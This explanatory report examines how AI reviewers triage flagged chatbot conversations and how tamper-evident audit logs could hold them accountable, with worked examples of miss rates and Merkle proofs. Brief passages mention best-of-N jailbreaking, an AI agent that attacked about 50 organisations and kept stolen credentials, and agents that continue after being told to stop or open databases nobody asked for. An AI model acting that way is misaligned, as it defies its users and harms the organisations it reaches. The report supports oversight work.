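# Accountability for AI systems that review flagged user conversations

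## How an AI reviewer handles flagged conversations

Companies that run AI chatbots check conversations for signs of misuse or danger, such as a user planning an attack or seeking help with a weapon. Staff can read only a small fraction of these conversations, so automated detectors scan them and flag those that may break a rule or show danger. A flag does not establish that a conversation does either. Several large companies now also use an AI reviewer, a model or agent that reads the flagged conversation and decides whether to dismiss it, act on it or escalate it. Escalation means passing a case from a machine to a person, or from a person to someone more senior or to an outside authority.

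An AI reviewer's decision can lead to a banned account or a report to the police. If most flags are false alarms, it will usually lead to no action. Either outcome can be a mistake. To hold the reviewer accountable, people must be able to record what it read, restrict what it can access and check what it decided. How hard this is depends on the stage of the process at which the reviewer is used.

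### From detector to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot over one evening about the manager who fired him, complains about the firm, and asks when the lobby of its building is unguarded. He may be planning an attack, or he may be writing the thriller he mentioned in another chat a week earlier.

The conversation first goes through a detector, usually a classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs classifiers on the user's prompts and the model's answers and assigns each harm a severity level. Another layer scores the customer's pattern of use on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether repeated attempts to break the safeguards suggest intent. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company uses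 versions of its Claude models as classifiers and can run several at once, each detecting a particular harm.

A conventional classifier has no access to the text of the policy it enforces. As OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers train it on thousands of labelled examples, and it infers the policy's boundary from them. It can match the lobby question to past examples of threats, but if its input is a single message, a courier's question about the lobby looks much the same.

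OpenAI's internal AI reviewer, Safety Reasoner, takes the written policy and the content together and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a similar reviewer for two fields, cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons. A fast classifier checks only whether a message concerns one of those fields. If it does, the safety reasoner classifies the chatbot's answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high, without needing a human decision.

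Microsoft uses its AI reviewer to help confirm the detectors' analysis and decide what to do about the customer. The company says flagged material "might be sampled" for this review, so a flag does not guarantee even an AI review.

Under Microsoft's rules, a person may review a flagged conversation when the automated review falls short of a confidence threshold in a complex case, or when no automated review is available. The employee needs a manager's approval for access, works from a secured workstation, and confirms or corrects the classification. This process can catch mistakes the model makes with low confidence, but those it makes with high confidence don't meet the condition for human review and remain uncorrected.

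OpenAI describes a larger role for people in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post about violence. It says trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. At this stage, staff might finally learn about the man's thriller. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for closer review, or find a violation. But OpenAI also lists reasoning models among its detection tools, so a model may have assessed the conversation before any person received it.

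The actions companies take range from mild to severe. Anthropic can steer Claude's next answer by adding instructions to its system prompt, the standing text that guides the model, or it can stop the answer entirely. It can also warn a user or close the account. Microsoft emails the customer and typically allows a chance to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. OpenAI bans users and tries to stop them from opening new accounts. It also notifies the police when it judges that a risk to others is imminent and credible.

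The user can then appeal. Anthropic counted about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and about 1,700 overturned bans, roughly one for every thirty appeals. This ratio is not the error rate of an AI reviewer, because Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons that have little to do with reading conversations, such as registration from an unsupported country, and many people with a good case may never appeal. A larger gap is that appeals test only the decisions that hurt a user. Nobody appeals a dismissal, because the user has no complaint and a possible victim does not know that the conversation exists.

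### Why companies put a model in the middle

Volume is the most obvious reason to have small classifiers choose what a large reasoning model reads. Anthropic writes that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) while limiting both computing cost and action against harmless content. Running a large reasoning model over all of it would be slow and expensive. OpenAI reported in 2025 that even with this filtering, safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

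Online platforms save computing power in the same way. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of language models in labelling training data, detection, review and appeals, and auditing. It recommends small, fast models for most content and large ones for harder cases, such as sarcasm, coded language or harassment that depends on context. The large model is not always more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its reasoning model, which works from a written policy. The reasoning model is more flexible because the company can rewrite the policy and apply it without retraining.

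Another reason is privacy, since many business customers do not want a stranger at the AI company to read their prompts, and some have no right to allow it. Microsoft added AI review to its privacy documentation in November 2024 and now makes it the default, with human review "as necessary". Of the prompts and answers under review, its system stores only those it holds for human readers. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic's policy for business customers who use its most capable models, similarly restricts staff access. By default, no employee can read the conversations Anthropic retains, and a person can open one only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag.

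This protection makes auditing harder. If a model dismisses a case and the company keeps no copy of the text, an auditor who arrives a week later might have the verdict but could not tell whether it was right.

Kath and colleagues also discuss the strain on human moderators, in terms of workload rather than trauma. Moderators face a heavy volume of cases and must apply complex policies that keep changing. A language model can condense a long thread, identify the relevant passage and draft an explanation that cites the rule. In their scheme, machines process easy cases quickly, and people concentrate on those that depend on culture, values or unclear intent. This division is sensible if somebody can tell which cases are easy, but in a system with an AI reviewer, the AI often makes that decision itself.

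### What it means to hold a reviewer to account

In everyday speech, accountability can mean openness, good conduct or responsibility. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's article on the institutions of the European Union, gives a narrower, testable definition. An actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

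Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as part of the definition of accountability, because without it an actor is merely volunteering information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's findings can put pressure on the minister. For the same reason, Bovens holds that transparency is not enough, since publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it. A company that publishes its number of bans is transparent, but it becomes accountable once somebody can ask about one of those bans, or about a case it dismissed, and can bring about consequences for a bad answer.

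The actors in Bovens's account are individuals and organisations. An AI reviewer is neither, and it cannot lose a job or pay a fine. The company that runs it therefore remains responsible for explaining who or what read a flagged conversation, why that reader decided as it did, and who checked the decision. The reviewer's verdicts and stated reasons serve as evidence.

A forum cannot judge a reviewer's conduct until it knows who or what read the conversation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen, whose description of accountability begins with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". A classifier, a reasoning model and two employees may all have read the conversation of the man who asked about the lobby. The model's name alone is not enough to reproduce its verdict. Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which the same model rated the same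 implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. Anyone who wants to reproduce a verdict also needs the model's version, its instructions and the policy text in force that day. An audit trail records who or what read a conversation, under what authority, what was decided and on what evidence.

It is harder to establish why an AI reviewer made a decision, even though it writes out its reasons at length. Kath and colleagues warn that a model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it reads well but does not reflect how the model reached its answer. They also cite evidence that fluent explanations lead moderators to accept more errors. A checker who reads only the reviewer's rationale may therefore approve a bad decision because it is well argued. One remedy listed in their survey is to show a counter-explanation beside the original,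 so that the human reader has to choose between two arguments.

The survey also reports that a model's errors can lean in one direction. Models tuned only to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, tended to miss abuse, while models tuned on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, tended to find too much of it. A reviewer built on the first kind would close real cases unnoticed, and one built on the second would send staff too many harmless ones. These models are several generations old, so the result does not show which way a reviewer leans in 2026, but it does show why a company has to measure this tendency in the model it uses.

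That measurement depends on who checked. In Bovens's terms, a second reader adds little accountability without the power to question the decision and have it changed. The reader also has to check the right cases, as simple arithmetic shows.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any company. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all conversations that are dangerous, is one in 100,000. The detector catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The AI reviewer keeps 90% of the true flags and dismisses 99% of the false ones.

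| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Detector's flags | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 | 0.9% |
| AI reviewer passes to people | 85 or 86 | about 100 | about 186 | 46% |
| AI reviewer dismisses | 9 or 10 | about 9,900 | about 9,910 | 0.1% |

A detector that wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless conversations still produces more than a hundred false flags for every true one, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is under 1%. The AI reviewer raises that to 46%. At ten minutes a case, people would need nearly 1,700 hours to read all the flags but only about 31 hours to read those the reviewer passes on, which gives companies a strong reason to keep the reviewer.

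Adding the reviewer raises the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that a detector or reviewer lets through. Of 100 dangerous conversations, the detector misses five and the reviewer dismisses nine or ten more. Together they miss 14 or 15, and the reviewer accounts for about two thirds of those.

Precision does not measure how many real cases the reviewer dismisses. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million conversations were dangerous, and that the flagging system and the AI reviewer performed as before. People would then receive about 955 cases, 90% of them real, and the staff would probably think the system was excellent. The reviewer would still be dismissing one true flag in ten, or 95 dangerous conversations.

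A company also cannot settle the matter entirely by testing in advance. OpenAI tests its misuse monitors on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples, and has experts validate the cases. These tests measure the miss rate only on cases whose correct answers are already known. In live traffic, nobody has labelled the dismissed conversations. Only about one in a thousand of them is dangerous in the example, so a supervisor who opened fifty at random would most likely find nothing wrong.

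If the man who asked about the lobby was planning an attack, his conversation may be among those nine or ten. He will not appeal, because no action was taken against him, and no employee will read the conversation unless a rule requires someone to check a sample of the conversations the AI reviewer dismissed.

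## Anthropic's log of who reads retained conversations

An auditor checking a sample of dismissed conversations needs their text and a record of who or what read them. Anthropic did not have this text for many of its business customers, because they had zero data retention contracts, under which it kept no prompts or responses after answering a request. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models and promised to log every time a reviewer reads the conversations it now keeps.

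### The 30-day rule

The rule first covered two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the rule, the newest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Their prompts and answers are stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers the models, then deleted automatically unless the data belongs to a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

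Thirty days was already the normal limit for business customers of Anthropic's API, the interface other software uses to call its models. The change therefore mainly affected customers who had negotiated zero retention. Some of these customers are temporarily exempt while Anthropic introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data themselves.

Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. A detector that evaluates each message alone cannot detect that a message is the three-hundredth attempt. Attackers can also spread espionage and extortion campaigns over many requests that each look harmless.

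Automated safety systems assess the retained data by default. Anthropic says that only a small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation, through a controlled process, and that each access goes into a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify".

A flag also affects how long Anthropic keeps a conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company keeps inputs and outputs for up to two years if its classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, and it keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. No person has to confirm the flag. If those flags were as imprecise as the detector's in the worked example above, about 99 of every 100 conversations kept for this reason would be harmless.

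These retention periods also limit what an auditor can check. Conversations that the detector missed are not flagged, so their text disappears after about a month, and anyone who wants to measure the detector's misses has to draw a sample before then. An auditor who arrives in the fourth year might find a score but no conversation to compare it with.

### How the help page changed

Anthropic has rewritten its public description of these protections since the launch. The June 9 version was titled *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. By July the company had changed the title and several of its promises, and by October it had removed the references to a technical white paper.

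| | June 9 | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person may read | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled path, for example after a flag for "potential harm" | As in July |
| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | No mention | No mention |
| What outlasts 30 days | Data in a safety investigation or under a legal duty | Data with an automated flag or under a legal duty | As in July |
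| White paper | Link | Link | No mention |
| Log of access | "Tamper-proof" | As in June | As in June |

The June wording named the only two conditions under which an employee could read a conversation. The July wording gives one example of such a condition and allows for others. It also drops the word "serious", which had made the standard for human reading stricter.

The July change to the deletion rule may simply have brought the help page into line with existing practice, since Anthropic's general policy for business customers already ties two-year retention to a classifier's flag. The change looks larger because a safety investigation suggests that somebody decided to investigate, whereas an automated flag needs no human decision.

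Reviewers may still use tools that block copying. Anthropic has not said that they stopped, but the current text no longer includes a promise that reviewers will use them.

The white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Data Retention and Review*, describes the threats to the retained data and the controls that protect it. The analyst firm Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), says the paper also explains when Anthropic keeps data beyond the 30 days. Removing the link from the help page did not withdraw the paper, but customers who start from that page now read the promise of a log without being directed to the document about the log's design.

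### Whether the log covers AI reviewers

The help page's phrase "every instance of access" could in principle include reading by a model, but two other accounts mention only human access. Forrester reported at the launch that Anthropic logs all human access to the retained data. The lawyer Richard Lutkus, in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (2026), quoted the company as having "instituted" such logging and asked whether it had tracked human access before.

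Anthropic's *Access Transparency* gives the most detailed description of the log, a feed that eligible business customers can request. Anthropic's internal tools add an event to the feed each time an employee views a customer's message. Classifiers and abuse-detection systems do not produce these events. Anthropic says an empty feed means "no human at Anthropic has viewed your content," but automated systems may still have processed all of it.

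The log that customers can see therefore records access by people but not by AI reviewers. Anthropic has not said whether its internal tamper-proof log is any broader. The company may well keep technical records of its models' runs, but it has not publicly promised to protect them from alteration or to show them to customers.

When Anthropic preserves a message beyond the normal period, it writes a preservation event to the customer's feed. In the June version of Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, this event always followed a human view. By November, an automated safety system could also trigger preservation. The event has the same fields in both cases, so it does not identify who or what made the decision. If no human view precedes the event, the customer can infer that software probably acted alone. The feed does not record automated decisions to dismiss a flagged conversation.

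The log records little even about human readers. Each event gives the time, the message's identifier, the employee's team and a reason code. Anthropic uses two codes for views, one for a safety review and one for an incident affecting the customer. It withholds the employee's identity, and the event has no field for what the employee decided. Events can take two business days to arrive. The feed keeps them for six years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, so a customer can still see that someone read a message long after Anthropic has deleted the text.

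This feed excludes Anthropic's consumer plans and its Claude for Enterprise seats, so the man who asked about the lobby would learn nothing from it if he had used an ordinary Claude account. It also excludes customers who reach Claude through Microsoft Foundry or Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). When Fable 5 launched, AWS required Bedrock customers to agree to share retained data with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now does any human review itself and Anthropic does not receive the content, so AWS is the company that has to account for human reading on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits that review to traffic a classifier has flagged.

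*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, found that neither company had published its specific criteria for calling something unsafe or an independent audit of its design. Anthropic also doesn't disclose on its help page how many reviewers are approved, how many conversations they open, or who inspects the log.

There is a reasonable case for leaving classifiers out of a customer's feed, because they run on every message and millions of routine events would bury the few human views the customer wants to find. The case for leaving out an AI reviewer is weaker. In the worked example, the detector scans 10 million conversations, but the AI reviewer reads only about 10,095. A log of the reviewer's decisions would be about a thousandth the size of a log of every scan, and those decisions, unlike the scans, can close a case.

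### How a tamper-evident log works

A company can overwrite any log it keeps on its own computers. A tamper-evident log lets somebody later detect an altered or deleted entry, though it can't prevent the change. By November, Anthropic had added a trial version of such a log to its customer feed, with a signed record that customers can check on their own computers.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same fingerprint for a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256.

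Suppose the log of the lobby case has four entries:

1. At 21:14 the detector flags the conversation for possible violence.
2. At 21:15 the AI reviewer reads it and dismisses it as fiction.
3. At 10:02 the next day an employee opens it for a sample check.
4. At 10:09 the employee upholds the dismissal.

**Hash chain.** The simplest design links each entry to the one before. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use it in a small open-source program. Writing e1 to e4 for the entries and H for the hash function, the program stores these values:

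- c1 = H(e1, "GENESIS"), where "GENESIS" is a fixed starting word
- c2 = H(e2, c1)
- c3 = H(e3, c2)
- c4 = H(e4, c3)

If the man later attacks the building, someone at the company might want to change "dismisses" in entry 2 to "escalates". The new text would not match c2. A program checks the log by recomputing every value from the beginning and reporting the first mismatch.

However, whoever controls the whole log can also recompute c2, c3 and c4, and the rewritten chain will pass the same check. Deleting entry 4 is even easier, since the first three entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this holds only if the auditor has an earlier copy of the final value from a source the company cannot change. They do list ways to get such a copy, including outside timestamping services.

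**Merkle tree.** A chain is also slow to check, because the auditor has to replay all of it and so needs every entry. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, arranges the hashes in pairs:

```
              root = H(h12, h34)
              /                \
      h12 = H(h1, h2)     h34 = H(h3, h4)
       /        \          /        \
   h1=H(e1)  h2=H(e2)  h3=H(e3)  h4=H(e4)
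```

The root, the single value at the top, depends on every entry. The company signs the root with the number of entries and the time, and so commits itself to the log's entire contents at that moment.

An **inclusion proof** lets a customer who receives entry 3 check that it is in the log without seeing the other entries. The company sends two hashes, h4 and h12. The customer computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the log contains the entry. The same proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. The proof covers only the fields that the company hashed. In Anthropic's feed, one identifier for the customer's workspace is not among those fields, so the customer cannot verify it this way.

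A **consistency proof** shows the customer that the log has only grown. On the first evening, when the log had two entries, the customer saved its signed root, h12. The log now has four entries, and the company sends h34 to show that it extends the earlier one. The customer combines h12 with h34 and checks that the result matches the new root. If the company had altered entry 2 overnight, the left half of the tree would have a different value, and the company could not find a hash that combines with h12 to give the new root.

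The company could still keep two logs, one for the customer and another, without entries 3 and 4, for a court, and each would pass its own proofs. A witness is an independent party that saves the latest root and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the two are consistent. If customers and courts accept only roots signed by enough witnesses, the company cannot show them different histories without the witnesses' help. Witnesses handle only hashes, so they never see a conversation. Anthropic's overview of its customer log mentions inclusion and consistency proofs but no outside witnesses. A customer can do some of this checking by saving every signed root and comparing it with any version the company gives to someone else.

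### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

The web has relied on logs like this for years. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, which is a signed statement from an authority that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google, and attackers used it to spy on people in Iran. The certificate looked valid to browsers, and Google had no list of issued certificates where it could have noticed the false one.

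Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs built on Merkle trees. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several logs and receives signed promises to include it. Chrome has required these promises for newly issued certificates since 2018. Site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. In September 2015, Google found that Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission.

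The logs made Thawte's certificate visible to the one organisation sure to recognise it as false, though they did not stop Thawte from issuing it. Browsers' requirement that certificates be logged matters just as much, because an unlogged certificate is of little use to its holder.

A log of AI reviewers has no equivalent of the browser unless the company builds one, because a model can read a conversation even if nobody logs the read. The company could copy the arrangement by encrypting the retained conversations and having the system that holds the keys unlock each one only after the log returns a signed receipt. A reviewer, human or AI, would then need a log entry to read a conversation.

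Some of Anthropic's business customers can get partial evidence of who reads their data from a log kept outside Anthropic. They can encrypt certain data with a key held at their own cloud provider, and Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the provider's audit log records every operation with the key. But Anthropic keeps keys in temporary memory for short periods, so several reads may follow a single use of the key, and the log cannot show how many.

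Another difference is that anyone can search the public certificate logs for a suspicious certificate, whereas a log of flagged conversations has to be private. The user is the person most likely to notice an improper read, but consumers have no access to the log.

### What the log cannot show

Even if every proof is valid, the log may be incomplete. Anthropic logs an event whenever someone views a message through its designated internal tools. If an engineer copied the underlying database another way, the log would contain no event, and the proofs would not reveal the copying. Only someone who examines the systems themselves can find such a route.

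A company can make some omissions visible by requiring log entries to come in pairs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest requiring the log for a high-risk system to show an approval before a deployment. A similar rule for AI review would require a verdict for every flag. If the log held 10,095 flags and 10,090 verdicts, an auditor would know that five verdicts were missing. The rule would not cover conversations that the detector never flagged.

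The log can also contain entries that were false when written. An employee who opens a celebrity's chats out of curiosity can choose the code for a safety review, and the hash will protect that false entry from alteration for years. An AI reviewer's entry might cite the current violence policy when the software had loaded last month's. The AI reviewer's written reasons may also misstate how it reached its decision.

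Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but does not show that one caused another. If the reviewer read a remark about a thriller and then dismissed the case, the log shows only that the dismissal came after the remark. An auditor could test whether the remark caused the dismissal by running the same model again without it, which requires a fairly complete log entry.

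### What an entry for an AI reviewer needs

Suppose the reviewer in the lobby case searched the man's earlier chats, found his remark about a thriller, and dismissed the flag. The entry below would let an auditor reconstruct that decision. The right-hand column shows where each item would go in the record format that Ojewale and colleagues propose.

| Field | Entry in the lobby case | Place in the proposal |
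|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of the reviewer | Model identifier |
| Instructions | Hashes of its prompt and of the violence policy in force | Deployment identifier, which leads to the configuration |
| Authority for access | The detector's flag, and the rule that allows a search of earlier chats | Approvals cover deployments; none for a single read |
| Passages read | All of this evening's chat; three messages from last week | Free-form details |
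| Tool calls | One search of the account's history, with the search terms | Free-form details |
| Verdict | Dismiss as fiction | Free-form details |
| Evidence | A pointer to the message about the thriller | Free-form details |
| Next decision-maker | None; case closed | Free-form details |

To reproduce the verdict, an auditor needs the model version and the instructions. The authority field concerns privacy. The flag covered one conversation, and the reviewer opened another. Even if its verdict was correct, the reviewer may not have been entitled to open that second conversation, and an auditor can check this only if the entry records the rule it relied on.

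The passages and tool calls help an auditor explain mistakes. If the reviewer had escalated the case without searching last week's chat, the auditor could see that it lacked the context and might recommend giving it wider access. If it had read the remark and escalated anyway, the fault would lie in its judgement or its instructions. The evidence field lets a checker go straight to the message that supposedly decided the case. Because the verdict has its own field, the company can hide it from a second reader in a blind review.

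The last field records who receives an escalation, because a case with no named recipient could sit in a queue while everyone assumes that someone else is handling it. For a dismissal, an entry of "none" shows the auditor that the AI reviewer made the final decision.

The proposal covers the upper rows better than the lower ones because it has a different purpose. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to be able to trace a language model from its training data to its repair after an incident. In one of their examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which version was running, what settings it had and who approved it. The trail records this, but the bank still has to study the conversation to learn why the customer got bad advice.

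A log of flagged-conversation reviews mainly needs to record individual decisions, but the proposal leaves most of their content to a field without fixed structure. Its section on incidents is closer to what is needed, since an entry should include who triaged the problem, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. The proposal also allows for "profiles" that make extra fields compulsory in a particular sector. A profile for AI review could require everything in the table, so that an entry without, say, the authority for access would be rejected.

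Their program attaches to common training and serving software and can record a hash of each request and response, which shows that this kind of logging needs little new code. They did not test how auditors use such a log or whether having one changes anyone's behaviour, and they name both as questions for future research. EU law already requires some logging, but a legal requirement would not answer those questions.

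The event Anthropic logs when a person views a conversation has some of the same fields. Its reason code gives the authority for the view in broad terms, and its message identifier shows what the person opened. It doesn't record a verdict, the evidence or who decides next, so a customer can learn from it that someone read the conversation but not what happened as a result. Extending it to AI reviewers would require new fields as well as new events.

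### The log as a second copy of the conversation

A log that contained every passage the reviewer read would be another store of the most sensitive conversations, kept for longer than the original. Thieves could steal it, or a court could order Anthropic to hand it over. Some organisations already object to Anthropic keeping even one copy. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic's retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

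The usual reply is to keep the text out of the log. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. The entry for the lobby case would then contain the identifier of the message about the thriller and a hash of its text. An auditor with permission could follow the pointer, read the message and hash it again to confirm that the reviewer had used the same text.

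A plain hash does not always hide a short message. If the text was "yes", someone with the log could hash common replies until one matched. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the company stores the number with the conversation and keeps it out of the log.

Nobody may edit the log, but the company can still delete conversations if it encrypts each one under a separate key and stores it outside the log. When the retention period ends, the company destroys the key and the random number. The conversation becomes unreadable, including in any backup that holds only the encrypted text. The hash stays in the log, so the log's proofs still work.

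Anthropic's customer-managed keys already work on this principle. *Customer-managed encryption keys* warns customers that the company keeps no copy of the key and cannot recover their data if they destroy it. The exception is messages preserved for an investigation, which matter most here. Anthropic encrypts these again outside the customer's key, so destroying that key erases everything else but leaves them intact. The customer learns from the preservation event that such material exists.

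Hashes and pointers do not remove all the sensitive information. An entry that links an account to a flag for child abuse could ruin someone even if the reviewer dismissed the flag as a mistake and the text is gone. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want companies to restrict and record access to the log. They also warn that having a log should not become an excuse for surveillance of users or workers.

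Erasing the text also limits accountability. Once the key is gone, an auditor can confirm that the reviewer dismissed the lobby case and that nobody has changed the entry, but can no longer judge whether the dismissal was right. A business customer that kept its own copy could still produce the conversation and match it to the hash if it had also received the random number. For other users' conversations, the company has to draw its sample of dismissed cases and have someone read them before it destroys the keys.

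## Designs that keep flagged content with the customer

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to check business customers' conversations for misuse while the customers keep the text. Both designs address the conflict behind Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Software needs a history of requests to recognise some attacks, but many banks, hospitals and law firms cannot let an AI company hold that history.

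Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Either question could be ordinary work for an engineer at a bank. Together they could be preparation for an attack, or for an authorised test of the bank's own defences.

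### The two systems

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on August 19, keeps content on infrastructure that the customer controls, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that continues after its user tells it to stop.

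When these systems identify a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate using its own records. The customer can also send OpenAI the relevant content, for instance to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Customers can store this traffic in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys and access rules. Flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

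Anthropic opened a public beta on November 23. Pogorelec reports that each flag produces a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses and can be loaded into a security team's usual monitoring software (*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026). The team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, 2026).

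| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where content is stored | Customer's infrastructure; encrypted storage at OpenAI in development | Customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses that option |
| What the AI reviewer reads | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the AI company receives | Category and severity of the alert | Customer's report; no automatic signal specified at the announcement |
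| Who investigates | Customer | Customer |
| Who can appeal | Customer, by sharing content | No route described at the announcement |
| Stage | Early testing in August; rollout planned from September | Public beta since November |

Both companies refer only to "automated systems" and don't say whether a classifier or a reasoning model makes the final decision. Either way, the software does an AI reviewer's job, since it reads stored conversations and selects which ones a person should see.

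It is less clear what Anthropic learns from a flag than what OpenAI learns. Under its older zero data retention contracts, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. It did not say in September whether it would do the same under the new system. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment.

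Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. On Bedrock, AWS set this period to end on December 31, 2026. The older safeguards for zero-retention customers screen each request separately, so they can miss patterns that span several requests. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day rule to catch such patterns, but it temporarily accepted the risk of missing them for these customers.

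### Content the companies still keep

Customers who sign up for zero retention may still leave data with the AI company. Anthropic lists features that fall outside the new arrangement and warns customers not to rely on its software to block those features. For example, a document uploaded through its Files API stays with Anthropic until the customer deletes it or it expires. A bank therefore has to know which features its developers use before it can tell its regulator that Anthropic holds none of its data.

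OpenAI makes an exception to zero retention for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It keeps these images for manual review and reporting because US law requires it to report apparent CSAM. OpenAI states this in a footnote that mentions only images, not written descriptions of abuse.

In these cases a person at OpenAI can compare the detector's flag with the image itself. OpenAI's staff can't check an alert about a cyberattack against the conversation unless the customer sends it to them.

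### Why customers want to read their own flags

Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers of flagged content still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, told the company that these reviewers had to be their own employees. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and these customers already have staff with the necessary training and clearance.

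Those staff also have context that the AI company lacks. If the engineer's questions set off an alert, the bank's security team can find out whether he was due to test the login system that week. An Anthropic employee with the same transcripts would have to ask the bank.

When an outsider is responsible for flagged activity, the customer has a strong interest in finding out. Pogorelec cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent targeted roughly 50 organisations, delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If someone ran such an operation through a bank's account, the bank would be both the customer and a victim. It would also be both if its own agent broke into an internal database that nobody had asked it to open.

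Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and discussed it with every US bank that regulators class as globally important to the financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, as saying his bank had helped shape the design because the industry needed it.

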